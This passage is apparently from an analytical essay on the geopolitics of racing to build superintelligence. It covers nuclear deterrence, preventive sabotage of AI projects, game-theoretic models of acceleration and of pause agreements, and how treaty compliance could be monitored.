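Nuclear-armed rivals are harder to dominate. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of interceptors could target each missile that got through. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that an attacker could never rehearse such a complicated strike under real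 conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver warheads.

An attacker would also need almost perfect reliability. If a country had 300 warheads and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 5 percent. To raise that chance to 97 percent, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each warhead. Superintelligence might eventually achieve this, but a leader would have to trust its AI's prediction enough to risk losing several cities if the prediction was wrong.

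Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence and if the jump in military capability were extremely fast. With gradual gains, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level. But the faster the jump, the less time the leader has to make sure it can control the system, and a country that loses control of its AI would not gain dominance, however far behind its rivals are.

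### Attacks before the lead matures

Rivals can also act before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. America's rivals may keep pace with the project if foreign spies can get into it, and may attack it before it succeeds if they can't. They could start with hacking or go as far as bombing data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

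They see three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, none of them promising:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race them.
- It might hide the project, but the power use, supply chains and movements of researchers would be hard to conceal.
- Its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

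Their argument assumes that superintelligence would be decisive, a premise they take from the advocates of racing. If it weren't decisive, rivals would have less reason to attack, but they might attack anyway, because governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a government could launch a preventive attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible.

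Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept rules on safety and proliferation. This timing is risky because a rival has the most reason to attack when it first sees that it will lose. An earlier offer might be safer, but the United States would have less to bargain with.

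Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to turn the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would know that if it tried to build superintelligence, the others would disable the project, so none would try.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips would gradually reduce the need for huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. If AI made the projects much harder to hack, missiles might be the only threat left. A government could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project and bomb it.

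Sabotage can close a gap without the follower improving. If an attack set the leader back a year, a rival six months behind would end up six months ahead, assuming nobody retaliated.

### Whether the leader would stop the others

Many arguments about winning the race depend on the rarely stated premise that the leader would use its lead to stop the followers. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that a decisive strategic advantage is only the ability to take over. The leader might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail.

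If the leader doesn't stop its rivals, a six-month lead means the world has one generally capable system for about six months, then two, and later several. The leader may still earn a lot of money in the meantime. But Branwen's question of what the leader would do after winning has no satisfying answer, and coming second is much less frightening than advocates of racing suggest.

The same premise strongly affects how much the leader's caution achieves. In Gan's simulations, two countries develop AI that eventually surpasses human scientists in every field, and each can cause a global catastrophe on the way. In one version, the danger ends when the first country reaches that level, for example because it intervenes to protect everyone. In the other, the second country continues development until it reaches that level too.

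| What the countries do | Risk of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

These percentages start from a guess by the AI Futures Project that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so their absolute size means little. The difference between the columns is more informative because it shows that a careful leader achieves little if a careless follower later goes through the same dangerous stage. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

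A leader unwilling to stop its rivals could give them its safety research instead. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 94 percent to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

### When a close rival makes developers hurry

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the decision to race using four numbers. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate at the expense of safety, without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one gets AGI first, for a payoff of $A$, and the other gets a smaller payoff, $B$.

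If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss $c$, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

Suppose $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $x$ is 30 percent. If both countries go at the normal pace, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, minus the cost of accelerating.

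| | If the cost is 1 | If the cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go at the normal pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 6.6 for that country, 3.4 for the other | 5.6 for that country, 2.4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 4 each |

When the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 2, a country that expects its rival to go at the normal pace should do the same. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it will bear the cost anyway. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates the second situation, which they call a trust dilemma.

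A country gains from accelerating alone if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

and in this example the left side is 1.6.

The formula helps explain why expecting rivals to catch up can make developers either calmer or more reckless. If the loser will soon have a similar system and the winner won't prevent that, coming second isn't so bad. Raising $B$ from 2 to 6 cuts the gain from accelerating to 0.8, so both countries could stay at the normal pace even when the cost is only 1.

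But speed is more valuable when a rival might catch up before the finish. Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, but we can do the same calculation for a country that is well ahead. If it would finish first 95 percent of the time at the normal pace and 98 percent of the time if it accelerated, accelerating gains it only 0.03 × 8 = 0.24, which is less than the 1 it loses by accelerating. Against a close rival, accelerating raises its chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent and gains it 1.6.

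The fixed cost may make joining a race look better than it is. If a second racer raised the cost from 1 to more than 2.6, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the risks the same way, which seems unlikely.

They then let the countries choose again in each round until someone develops AGI. Let $p$ be the chance that nobody does so in a given round. In the meantime, a country earns $C$ per round if both go at the normal pace and $F$ if it accelerates alone. If each country has to stick to one pace throughout, both will choose the normal pace only if

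$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\big] < C-F$$

With the first set of numbers and a cost of 1, a country has to earn 0.07 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 50 percent, the country has to earn 0.6 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. In practice, a company that accelerates may well earn more straight away because it has a better product to sell. Restraint would then need further support, such as a threat to accelerate if the other side does.

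### How much caution a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or devote much of its compute to safety. It could give up part of a two-year lead to do so, but he expects it would keep racing for fear of China if its lead were only two months.

Gan estimates that the leader could pause for longer. A leader six months ahead could halt for about 12 months before the follower caught up. Its lead would then be gone, but in the model it pulls ahead again after restarting because its compute has kept growing.

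Gan also finds that the timing of the leader's slowdown matters a great deal. One policy is to slow development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling. This would cut the leader's risk of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if it had no rivals, but with a follower racing behind it, the same policy raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up with dangerous systems of its own.

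In the model, a leader does better to pause at the start of the takeoff, which conflicts with Aschenbrenner's idea of pausing in the middle. Pausing that early is also awkward in practice, because developers may not know what they need to fix until they have built something close to the dangerous system.

Better security would also reduce the risk from 29 to 18 percent if it halved the rate of diffusion, because the leader could pause for longer.

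A leader may let its rival catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A disaster that ruins both companies becomes possible when either company's system gets ahead of safety research. In one possible outcome, the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the follower catches up, and both continue at that speed.

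At some levels of risk, the leader gains by slowing down only if it expects the follower to slow down as well. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the risk is low enough, both companies race whatever they expect of each other, but if it is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival won't.

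### Secret progress and broken promises

The delay before a new model's release would let a company break an agreement to slow down long before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that if a company doing safety research advances at a fraction $g$ of full speed, and each company's progress stays hidden for a time $L$, the cheater gets ahead by $L(1-g)$. With safety research at half speed and a delay of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can't close this gap by racing afterwards, because both companies then develop at the same maximum speed.

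The agreement survives only if honest restraint is worth at least as much as a secret head start followed by a race. If the risk of disaster is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the best system is ahead of safety research, their condition becomes

$$\frac{1-e^{-mL}}{m}+\frac{e^{-mL}}{n} \le \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

with $m = r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda$ and $n = r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda$. Here $\alpha$ is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, $\beta$ is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and $r$ is how heavily it discounts the future.

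In an example with invented numbers, a year of full-speed progress multiplies a company's profits by 3.3 ($\alpha = 1.2$), a year of full-speed progress by its rival cuts them by a third ($\beta = 0.4$), and profits a year away are worth 37 percent as much as profits today ($r = 1$). Safety research again moves at half speed.

| Chance of disaster in the first year of a race | Longest delay at which the agreement survives |
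|---|---|
| 33% or less | none |
| 36% | 5.5 months |
| 39% | 13 months |
| 42% | 25 months |
| 45% or more | any delay |

A delay of seven months, about as long as OpenAI took to release GPT-4, would break the agreement at a 36 percent risk but not at 39 percent. Companies with slightly different estimates of the danger could therefore disagree completely about whether to trust each other. The risks in the table are very high because these companies are impatient and care only about their own profits. If they cared about harm to everyone else, smaller risks would be enough to sustain the agreement.

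Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress, so rivals would learn of cheating sooner.

### How long a mutual pause can last

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty between the United States and China would be unstable because either could secretly race ahead. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. In AI, a country that broke the treaty could gain such an advantage if a lead of a few months were enough.

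Gan works out when two countries would keep such an agreement anyway. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival finds out in time, the rival resumes development and both get 1. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance $q$ of catching the cheater in time satisfies

$$3.2(1-q) + 1 \times q \le 2.5$$

which requires $q$ to be at least 32 percent. That is a surprisingly low standard for inspectors. But it only removes the incentive to cheat, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

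How much monitoring this takes depends on how long the inspectors have. If they would find a violation at a rate of $m$ per month and have $w$ months before the cheater catches up, then $q = 1-e^{-mw}$, so $m$ has to be at least $0.383/w$. Growing compute cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 after two years, so $m$ then has to be about twice as high. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$. Since pausing raises that payoff by only 1.5 compared with racing, neither country will monitor once $w$ falls below 6.9 months.

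| Months into the pause | Time to catch a cheating follower | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1 |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. By comparison, the pause proposed in *AI 2040* would last five years. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably:

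| Change | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research during the pause | month 25.5 |
| The leader needs a month to restart after finding a violation | month 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never starts |
| The follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | it never starts |

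These dates are not forecasts. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, which determine the payoffs. When the payoffs use the much higher risks from the simulations, resuming the race is at first too dangerous for the leader, so its threat to resume isn't credible. In that case, the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

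Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the paused leader, even briefly. In the same model, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and reaches the final milestone first. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

Whatever the exact payoffs, detection that is fast enough when a pause begins can become too slow as the pause goes on. A treaty that requires cheating to be detected within a year might be adequate when both sides sign it. A year later, a cheating follower could catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who took ten months to detect the cheating would be too late. The parties would have to speed up detection as the pause went on, or agree in advance to end the pause before a follower could catch up undetected.

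Faster detection requires more intrusive inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but not the danger of giving a rival such access.

The countries could also stop adding chips during the pause. In Gan's model, a follower would then still need 12 months to catch up, however long the pause lasted. Inspectors would have to watch chip factories and look for undeclared data centres as well as secret training runs. Both governments would also have to give up computing power that their businesses wanted for ordinary work.
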